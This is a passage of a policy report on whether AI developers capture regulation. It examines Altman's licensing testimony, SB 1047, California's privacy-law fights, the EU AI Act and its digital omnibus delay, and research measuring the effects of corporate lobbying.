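OpenAI had commercial reasons to like this proposal. It had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, with help from outside experts, so the rule would have required rivals to do what OpenAI already did. A licence requirement is also a much stronger barrier than a duty to publish documents, because a company can't sell its product until it has the licence. If a licence took a year to obtain, a startup with ten months of cash would run out of money while it waited.

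However, Altman also told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers, the groups he was accused of trying to keep out. He said the easiest threshold for regulation would be the amount of computing used, but he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told another senator that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems and did not think existing models needed them.

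Altman preferred a threshold based on a model's capabilities, which would cover a startup that found a much cheaper way to build a frontier model. A threshold based on computing power might exempt it. That startup might be the competitor OpenAI had most to fear, but its model could also be as dangerous as OpenAI's, so someone who cared only about safety would want to cover it too. Altman could have preferred a capability threshold to limit competition or to improve safety, and nothing he said at the hearing shows which motive he had.

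The other two witnesses don't fit the theory neatly. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies, also supported licences and wanted outside scientists to review each company's case that its product was safe. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older company than OpenAI, opposed creating an agency.

### The investors' case

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain and runs a fund that invests in AI startups, made a charge similar to Andreessen's. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, arguing that laws should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb.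 The comparison supports his worry about open models, whose developers can't control what others do with them. It gives less support to the charge of capture, because people with honest motives can also write a law that regulates the wrong thing.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that competition gives large developers a reason to exploit them. Quality-adjusted prices for AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, with about ten more close behind. Entrepreneurs who have not yet started their companies have no lobbyists, so legislators rarely hear from the competitors that a new rule would keep out.

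These are good reasons to expect large developers to try to capture the rules. But the R Street Institute gives no example of a large developer obtaining an AI rule that shut out a rival, and the falling prices suggest that no such barrier has worked so far. The institute also suggests that companies take part in lawmaking because they fear harsher laws if they stay out. Companies with that motive would try to weaken the rules, which would often reduce costs for their smaller competitors too.

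In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf describes capture as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves", examines the harms captured safety rules could cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Such a warning can justify size exemptions and conflict-of-interest rules before anyone has misbehaved. To show that a company captured a particular bill, a critic would need evidence of what that company did.

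### How well the theory fits SB 1047

If SB 1047 had protected the largest developers from competition, they should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic, which was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, gave the bill qualified support, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was newer still, endorsed it. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts, though the sample is small and Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI.

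The bill's contents don't fit the theory well either. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so most startups would have had no direct duties. It also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that would have made it cheaper for startups and researchers to compete with large companies. A company trying to shut out startups would not want a bill that included such a plan, even if the cluster might never have been funded.

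Anthropic's role in the amendments is better evidence for the charge, because the company helped rewrite a law it expected to be bound by. But most of its requests would have made compliance easier for every covered developer, including its rivals. A company that wanted to use the law as a barrier would have tried to keep the burden high. Its proposed $10 million minimum for fine-tuning also protected small companies. The request that best supports the charge was to drop the uniform pricing rule, which Wiener had meant to help startups.

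Anthropic might still have gained an advantage over companies of its own size, because it already had a safety policy. Spending an extra $2 million a year would not trouble OpenAI or Meta, but a delay might. If a rival had to delay a product earning $1 billion a year by three months to finish testing, it would lose about $250 million in sales, and Anthropic could win some of those customers. Anthropic could also have supported the bill because, without a law, a careful developer risks losing business to a careless one. Its endorsement was hesitant, which would be surprising if it saw the bill as a way to hurt rivals.

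People who believe the charge can answer that SB 1047 was poorly suited to serving the largest developers. It offered no government licence that would keep competitors out, and it exposed rich companies to lawsuits and to fines that rose with the cost of their models. OpenAI could therefore have wanted a federal licence and still opposed this bill. That would explain Altman's record, but people who argue this must give up the claim that SB 1047 itself was designed to benefit the largest developers.

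### Who paid for the safety groups

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen extended the charge to campaigners, arguing that people who warn about AI for a living profit from public alarm. SB 1047's sponsors had wealthy backers. The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored the bill, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped start the Economic Security Project, the national group behind Economic Security California Action.

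Moskovitz's investment created a real conflict of interest, and people who relied on the Center's advice should have known about it. But the investment is weak evidence of a plan to help Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Sponsors working for Anthropic would also probably not have produced a bill that the company declined to support until Wiener changed it.

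People paid by safety groups have a reason to keep warning about AI, but Andreessen's investments in AI gave him at least as strong a reason to dismiss the warnings. Accusing a bill's supporters of capture is a useful way to lobby against the bill, because it lets investors present their own interests as a defence of small companies. The accusation could still be true, but it needs the same evidence as an accusation against OpenAI or Google.

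### Supporting regulation but opposing bills

A company that supports regulation in general may still oppose every actual bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry, says companies welcomed federal safety work that relied on industry expertise, then fought SB 1047's narrow requirements "with all their might". Altman's position also changed. In May 2025, two years after calling for licences, he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

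One explanation is that endorsing regulation in a speech has almost no downside for a company and makes it look responsible. Another is that companies prefer a federal rule, which they might help to write, to a state bill with fines. Altman may also have adapted to a new administration that disliked AI rules. On any of these explanations, companies would push for weaker or later laws, which is the opposite of what Andreessen warned about. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about this push for weaker or later laws. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common industry arguments were complaints about red tape and stifled innovation.

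Ball writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and that large firms have more often exploited rules that already existed. His example is Amazon, which the legal scholar Lina Khan described as planning its growth around antitrust law.

One example is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and at least one other case does not fit it easily. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed that platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook had already built such systems, though he suggested that the standard could be lower for smaller platforms. State privacy laws support Ball's claim better, because Amazon and its trade groups pushed for laws that companies of any size could easily obey.

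Ball worries more about other industries. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health care providers, teachers and media companies, whose interest groups are among the most powerful in the country. They could ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Such a rule might protect clients, and it would certainly give the professionals more work. It would fit Yandle's theory more closely than SB 1047 does, and the largest AI developers would be among those harmed.

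### Safety research as an argument against laws

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite charge to Andreessen's, arguing that companies can use their safety work to avoid binding rules. In 2003, the legal scholar Tim Wu described how file-sharing networks used software design to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge extend his idea to laws that don't exist yet, and argue that model tests, alignment techniques and open-source releases can steer legislators towards voluntary standards.

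Their best example is testing. A company promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has become dangerous, and calls the tests rigorous so that people will trust the promise. It also says the science of testing is too new to write into law. The obvious next step is more research on testing. The companies pay for some of that research, and it makes the voluntary promise look more solid. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

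A safety test can be good enough to give a company useful warning and still be too crude for a court to use in deciding whether to impose a fine. But immature tests also make the voluntary promises that depend on them less reliable.

Open-source exemptions raise a similar problem. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exemptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Google had asked for one in the European Union's AI Act, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. Yew and Judge point out that companies can stretch the term "open source" if the law defines it loosely. Meta applies the term to its Llama models, although critics dispute that they qualify. An exemption meant for volunteers and small developers could therefore protect Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

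Yew and Judge don't argue that the safety methods fail. A test that protects the public can also help a company argue against a law. SB 1047 may support their case better than they realised. After Anthropic argued that the science was immature, the Legislature removed most fines for developers that had not yet caused harm.

Their theory fits the auditing laws of 2026 less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic backed those in Illinois and California. Broader trade groups opposed California's. Andreessen could fairly cite this as better evidence for his charge than anything from 2024, since the largest developers were now asking for binding rules that other companies did not want. But Illinois requires audits only from large frontier developers, so the startups he wanted to protect do not have to pay for them.

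## Technology rules that passed despite industry opposition

The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws was one of several defeats for large technology companies. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, although Google, Facebook and Amazon had paid to fight the ballot measure that led to it. In 2024 the European Union (EU) adopted an AI Act that imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, although OpenAI, Google and three national governments had tried to avoid or weaken those duties. Industry groups then sought to amend or delay both laws, and had more success in Europe.

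### The ballot initiative behind California's privacy law

Californians can propose a law themselves and put it to a statewide vote if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, did this after a Google engineer told him how much the company knew about people. In 2017 legislators had given in to technology companies and let a privacy bill stall, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*

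Mactaggart's campaign submitted about 625,000 signatures, and California's secretary of state confirmed on 25 June 2018 that it had more than the 365,880 it needed. Until then, the existing law would have stayed in place if negotiations with the companies failed. Now voters would decide in November on a text that the companies had not negotiated and that legislators could not easily amend afterwards. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor who advised the campaign, told IAPP that amendments would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

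Both sides could avoid a vote on the initiative because a 2014 state law let an initiative's sponsors withdraw it if the legislature passed something they could accept. The deadline was 28 June. That day, both houses passed the compromise, AB 375, without a vote against it, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it within two hours.

The companies had spent surprisingly little against the initiative. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, the opposition committee, which CalChamber sponsored, raised $2.15 million and spent $1.28 million. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon gave $200,000 each, and Amazon and Microsoft gave $195,000 each. Mactaggart alone put in $3 million. IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) mentions estimates that the companies could have spent $100 million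 by November. But they would have been campaigning against a privacy measure months after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April and said it hoped the legislature would find a solution.

### What each side gave up

The companies most feared the initiative's right to sue, which would have let people claim $1,000 per violation. A company that unlawfully sold data about a million Californians could have owed them $1 billion. Mactaggart recalled that industry representatives said they could accept most of the text but told him, "we hate your private right of action".

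| Subject | 2018 initiative | AB 375 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to see what a company has collected | Yes | Yes |
| Right to have data deleted | No | Yes |
| Right to stop a company passing data on | Sale, and sharing for commercial purposes | Sale |
| Lawsuits by consumers | For any violation | For data breaches |
| Charging more to people who opt out | Prohibited | Allowed in some cases |
| Annual revenue that brings a company under the law | $50 million | $25 million |

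AB 375 left most enforcement to the attorney general, who had to give a business 30 days to fix a violation before fining it. Mary Stone Ross, who wrote much of the initiative, told IAPP that the bill didn't go "nearly as far". She was right about enforcement and data sharing, since many companies share data without selling it. But AB 375 added the right to deletion and covered smaller businesses, so Mactaggart had reason to say he preferred it. Ross opposed withdrawing the initiative, but her two partners outvoted her.

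An initiative can also serve an industry. The same week, soda companies that had spent more than $7 million on signatures withdrew a measure that would have made all local taxes harder to pass. In return, the legislature banned new local soda taxes for 12 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). Public health groups had no part in those talks. Assembly member Jim Wood called the week's bargaining extortion. Mactaggart acknowledged the cost of gathering signatures gives rich people enormous leverage, but argued that they needed it where an industry already had a grip on the Capitol.

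### The amendments that companies sought

AB 375 did not take effect until January 2020, and once Mactaggart withdrew his initiative, he could no longer threaten legislators with it that year. On 6 August 2018, more than 30 industry groups asked for immediate changes to the law. Legislators passed a bill that month that corrected drafting errors and made clear that consumers could sue only over data breaches. As the industry had requested, the bill also specified that items such as internet addresses counted as personal information only if they could be connected to a person or household.

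The most important fight in 2019 was over AB 873, which a coalition led by CalChamber sponsored. The bill would have narrowed the law's definition of "personal information" by removing the phrase "capable of being associated with" and the reference to households. Every right in the law depends on that definition, so people cannot ask to see data that falls outside it, have it deleted or stop its sale.

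CalChamber's side gave reasonable examples. A shop that records the internet addresses of visitors who never log in might have to search them all to answer one customer's request, and an abusive partner might request a household's data from a company and learn where the other partner had been. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 873* (2019) suggested narrower solutions. The law could cover data "reasonably capable" of being associated with someone, and the attorney general could require stronger proof of identity for household requests. *AB 873* also noted that the bill changed "includes" to "may include" in the list of personal information, which could let a business decide for itself whether data that plainly identified someone counted.

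The Assembly passed AB 873, but it failed on a 3–3 vote in the Senate Judiciary Committee that July. Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail* reported that Jacqui Irwin, who introduced the bill, had refused the committee's amendments. She said the bill would make the existing law workable for small businesses and warned that Congress might otherwise override that law. Hannah-Beth Jackson, who chaired the committee, called the existing law "a pretty weak cup of tea" and said AB 873 would turn it into water.

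Another bill, AB 1416, would have let businesses sell data for some purposes even after a consumer had opted out. Its author withdrew it before the hearing. The legislature passed five modest amendments that year. EFF complained that it also blocked bills by Jackson and Buffy Wicks to strengthen the law. CalMatters concluded that neither side had won a significant change.

### What the 2020 initiative locked in

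Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020 with Proposition 24, which passed with 56% of the vote. It let consumers opt out of the sharing of their data as well as its sale, ended the automatic 30 days businesses had to fix violations, and created the California Privacy Protection Agency with at least $10 million a year. This time he did not offer to withdraw the measure. "If you don't do anything, they will win eventually," he said of the companies, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

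Under California's constitution, legislators can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. Proposition 24 does allow some amendments, although Ballotpedia wrote that it could not be amended without the voters. Section 25, which Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 25. Amendment* reproduces, lets a simple majority of each house amend the law if the changes "are consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act". That purpose is to further protect consumers' rights, according to the official text in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020). Legislators can therefore strengthen the law with an ordinary vote, but a court could strike down a bill that weakens it, such as another AB 873.

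This makes mistakes that burden businesses harder to correct than mistakes that harm consumers. Some privacy advocates opposed Proposition 24, including Ross and the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches. The president of the Consumer Federation of California said the measure's 52 pages were full of "giveaways to Facebook".

Section 25 limits the legislature, but not the agency that writes the detailed rules. In 2025 the agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after business groups and Governor Newsom objected. Section 25 also can't stop Congress from overriding the law, or companies from promoting a weaker model elsewhere, as they did with Virginia's privacy law. In California, though, the companies have not undone the rights they conceded in 2018.

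### Europe's dispute over general-purpose models

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common version. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how people used them and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because they have no single use, so Parliament and the Council began adding rules for them.

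Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use rather than on those that built it.

That argument is partly right, because an employer knows it is using a chatbot to rank applicants and the developer may not. But only the developer knows what data went into the model and can retrain it if it is unsafe. If the law put every duty on the employer, a company with 50 staff would have to answer for a model it could not inspect.

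OpenAI won part of what it wanted in the European Parliament's text of June 2023, which did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves but gave their developers a separate, shorter list of duties. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

Governments posed the greater threat to those duties. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models, initially without penalties, according to Reuters. Two young European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules. The three governments said the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, and they wanted European companies to be able to compete with American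 ones.

Birhane and colleagues cite Cédric O as an example of the revolving door. He was France's minister for digital affairs before becoming a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to the company. His contacts may well have helped Mistral, but France had backed domestic technology companies for years and might have taken the same position without him. The argument about European independence looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

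Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, 84 of them with industry. It also estimates that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU on all subjects. These figures show industry's access, but they are poor evidence that it prevailed, since Parliament refused to drop the duties and the December 2023 agreement included them.

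### The duties that survived

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of free, open models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training computation. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce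 them since August 2026.

A code of practice details how developers can comply. Independent experts drafted it with companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights became optional. The final code does not require signatories to assess some risks to fundamental rights, but they must still assess four dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

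Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code, and it has to show compliance in some other way. In 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to issue formal legal acts approving such codes. Its stated reason was that the codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval was not strictly necessary. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

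### The digital omnibus

The EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

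| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

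The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons: technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance was costing more than expected. The standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

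Birhane and colleagues point to lobbying, arguing that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call for simplification. They also cite reports of the technology industry's outsized influence on the standards. If companies had slowed the standards and then cited the delay, that would be strong evidence of capture, but nobody has shown that they did. Companies also had a fair complaint that they would have to prove compliance without standards.

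The standards were late, which explains the new dates better than it explains the changes to the Act's content. Companies used to have to ensure that staff using AI understood it well enough, and now they have to "take measures to support" that understanding. The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether some products count as high-risk. It also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machines, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028. The EU says these changes reduce burdens and overlaps without lowering protection. That is plausible for machinery if the new requirements are equivalent, but less plausible for staff training, because the duty is now weaker.

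The delay will also have effects after 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt from them until the developer significantly changes the design. If a company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to meet them from the first sale.

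Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, was disappointed, as the industry's critics were, but because she wanted the changes to go further. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. She is right that most high-risk duties remain in the law. As of December 2026, though, none of them is binding yet, and companies have another year to ask for more changes.

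### Why the companies lost

Public attention helped in both cases. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke while Mactaggart was collecting signatures, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI Act. Divisions within the industry also helped. The search company DuckDuckGo supported Mactaggart's initiative, and Facebook left the campaign against it. In Europe, small companies that build products on other firms' models had reason to want those firms to take on some of the Act's duties.

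But SB 1047 also had public attention and a divided industry, and it failed. A veto would leave its opponents with no new law, an advantage the companies lacked in the other two cases. In California in 2018, the alternative to a deal was a ballot vote on a stricter text. In the EU, Parliament could refuse to pass the AI Act without rules for general-purpose models, and most governments wanted an Act before the European elections of June 2024. Three cases can't prove that this advantage decided the results, but it explains them better than money does, since the companies could easily have outspent Mactaggart.

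Timing may explain why some rules then lasted. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and developers had prepared to comply. The standards for the high-risk duties were not ready, so postponing those duties, like postponing Colorado's AI law, took away nothing that people were already using. The high-risk duties also affected manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe, so the call for delay had much broader support than OpenAI and Google had in 2023.

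## What research says about corporate influence on technology rules

A few AI bills can't show how much lobbying changes laws in general, because each bill's outcome also depended on its author, the governor and the politics of the time. Researchers have therefore interviewed insiders, counted news reports, followed hundreds of proposals through Congress and run an experiment on congressional offices. The studies of AI mostly describe how companies try to influence policy. Attempts to measure whether they succeed mainly cover other industries, and federal rather than state policy.

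### What experts and reporters notice

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, while Scott Wiener was preparing and introducing SB 1047. They spoke to people from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

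| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
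| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting includes telling officials that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, offering a company's own safety policy as the starting point for a law, and shifting debate to technical questions. One former congressional staffer compared this last tactic to debating the military with the military's own statistics.

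On academic capture, the same staffer said companies don't need to pay anyone to change their mind, because they can support researchers "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". An academic with industry funding may therefore be sincere, but the funding may still matter because it gives one side of a scientific argument more staff, computers and publicity.

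Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead of interviews, searching 100 articles for their 27 mechanisms of capture and recording 249 instances. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that experts had built over months of discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

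How the team chose articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. A collection of articles about capture will naturally contain many examples of it. But the Reuters figures may be too low, since reports about a summit mostly cover speeches and announcements, and lobbyists do much of their work in private.

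Two team members independently labelled each of the 100 articles. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, but a different team could easily have agreed on different labels.

The count also includes conduct that most definitions of capture would leave out. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most frequent category was "elusion of law", which covers companies ignoring or stretching existing rules on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. Breaking copyright law may do harm, but it doesn't steer a rule away from the public interest, as the Carpenter and Moss test requires. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how these mechanisms affected regulation, but they conclude that policymakers should treat the AI industry's power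 as an emergency. A count of 249 instances can't support that conclusion by itself.

Interviews and news reports are good at showing that a channel of influence exists. An expert who has attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts can describe something that no lobbying report contains. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in four, but those counts do not show that agenda-setting is nearly four times as powerful, since one donation might win a decisive vote when a hundred speeches about China win none. Measuring an effect requires some idea of what officials would have done without the company's efforts, which neither interviews nor news reports provide.

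Tran and colleagues' study of public comments also doesn't show whether agencies changed their rules, because it measured what commenters cited. But they describe an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a well-funded group's comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

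### Whether the richer side wins

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington. They chose the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what each had most recently lobbied Congress on, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010). This produced many obscure issues and a few famous ones, whereas choosing issues from newspapers gives mostly famous ones.

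About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources such as money, lobbyists and members explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, so knowing each side's resources would have helped only slightly in predicting the winner.

Money can matter in lobbying even when it is only weakly linked to success, because two well-funded sides can block each other while either could lose if it stopped spending. On most of the 98 issues, the two sides had roughly similar resources, whether large or small. Only 19 had a large imbalance. The richer side was defending existing policy in seven of those and won six. It wanted change in the other twelve and got some in five. The numbers are small, but they suggest that money helps most when the other side has little and when the aim is to prevent change.

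The president's position mattered more than either side's resources. Groups seeking change had an estimated 24% chance of getting any within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. A governor with a veto has similar power, so SB 1047's opponents had good reason to concentrate on Newsom after losing in the legislature.

The sample leaves out issues that nobody was paid to work on. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the researchers thought money bought a place in the debate even if it didn't buy victory, and that the issues of the poor were missing from Congress's agenda. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying. A company that won a favourable law 20 years ago and now only has to defend it starts with an advantage that won't show up in a study of new campaigns.

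### How small effects can justify large budgets

The economist Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, explained why lobbying may be worth the money to companies even if it rarely changes the result. Kang traced 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–08 and combined that record with the lobbying reports of energy companies and their trade associations.

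Kang tracked policies instead of bills because Congress often moves provisions from one bill to another. A solar energy tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law in the financial industry bailout. In the data, 1.1% of bills passed, compared with 8.4% of policies. California's AI laws should be studied the same way. SB 1047 failed, but its whistleblower protections and its requirement for a published safety document returned in SB 53. CalMatters' 60% success rate for corporate lobbying is based on bills, so it would not reflect that connection.

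On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points, or roughly one policy in 2,000. Kang still estimated that companies earned back their costs plus a profit of 137% to 152%. The two results fit together because the policies were worth so much:

**expected return = change in probability × value of the outcome ÷ cost**

Suppose an AI bill would cost a company $200 million, and the company spends $1 million lobbying against it. If this lowers the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 48%, the expected saving is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, which is a 300% profit on the lobbying. The company would break even if it lowered the chance by only half a percentage point.

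Outsiders would be very unlikely to detect this effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 48% by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 9,800 bills that companies lobbied against and another 9,800 similar bills that they didn't. The states have passed only a few safety laws for frontier models. A company can therefore have a sound reason to lobby even though its critics can't prove that the lobbying made a difference.

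A small effect can also be expensive for everyone else. If the bill in the example was worth $1 billion to the public, lowering its chance of passing by two percentage points cost the public $20 million on average, while saving the company $4 million.

The formula also explains why modest lobbying budgets reveal little. Google spent about $950,000 on California lobbying in the summer of 2024, excluding money for the two associations' advertising campaigns. Even if Google had spent all of that on SB 1047 and expected the bill to cost it $100 million (an invented figure), it would have broken even by lowering the bill's chances of becoming law by just under one percentage point. The major oil companies spent $160 million on lobbying, while Kang (2015), in a summary of the energy study, put the total value of the policies to them at over $400 billion.

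### How far to trust the energy figures

Kang's estimated returns on lobbying depend on the assumption that companies spend until another dollar would bring in no more than a dollar. The model needs this assumption because federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending but not how much went to each policy. If companies lobby out of habit, or because a trade association keeps asking for money, the model will overstate what the policies were worth to them. Congress had put a price on 27 of the policies, most of them for renewable energy, and the average was $736 million. The model came close to this, with an estimate of $770 million for policies aimed at renewable energy companies.

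In Kang's model, opposing a policy also appears to work much better than supporting one. By spending $3 million, a group acting alone could raise a policy's chances by at most 0.05 percentage points or lower them by at most 1.2. This difference is consistent with the many ways Congress can stop a bill, but the estimate for opponents is so uncertain that the true effect could plausibly be zero. The difference may also disappear in another version of the model.

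Kang's small average is a poor guide to how lobbying affected SB 1047, because it covers 538 policies, more than 70% of which never reached the floor of either house. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on one large bill, the American climate bill of 2009. Companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. The researchers estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, about 240 times Kang's average. SB 1047 had more in common with that bill than with a typical energy provision.

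### Why lobbied bills differ from other bills

Kang's data show that comparing proposals that companies lobbied on with proposals they ignored can be a badly misleading way to measure the effect of lobbying.

| Who lobbied on the policy | Share of all policies | Share that became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 14.5% | 0% |
| Supporters only | 41.8% | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 12.6% | 4.4% |
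| Both sides | 31.0% | 13.8% |

Policies that faced only opposition became law more often than policies that nobody lobbied on, because companies don't pay to fight proposals that are unlikely to pass. They spend most when they expect a close result, so heavy lobbying tends to accompany bills with a real chance of passing. A fair comparison has to account for that chance, which nobody can observe directly.

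Comparing donations with votes can overstate or understate corporate influence. Companies give money to politicians who already agree with them, so donations and votes can line up even if the money changed nothing. A company might instead give most to politicians who are wavering. Some of them would still vote against it, so its donations would appear to have little effect even if they had persuaded several others.

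Influence over what legislators never propose is even harder to measure. Kang started from policies that someone had put into a bill, and points out that companies may keep other policies off the agenda simply by being present. Suppose a state senator leaves compulsory audits out of an AI bill because SB 1047's audits attracted so much opposition. No lobbyist has to call and no committee removes anything, so a researcher who compares the first draft with the final law finds no change. Studies of bills and votes are worst at detecting agenda-setting, the channel that most of Wei and colleagues' experts named.

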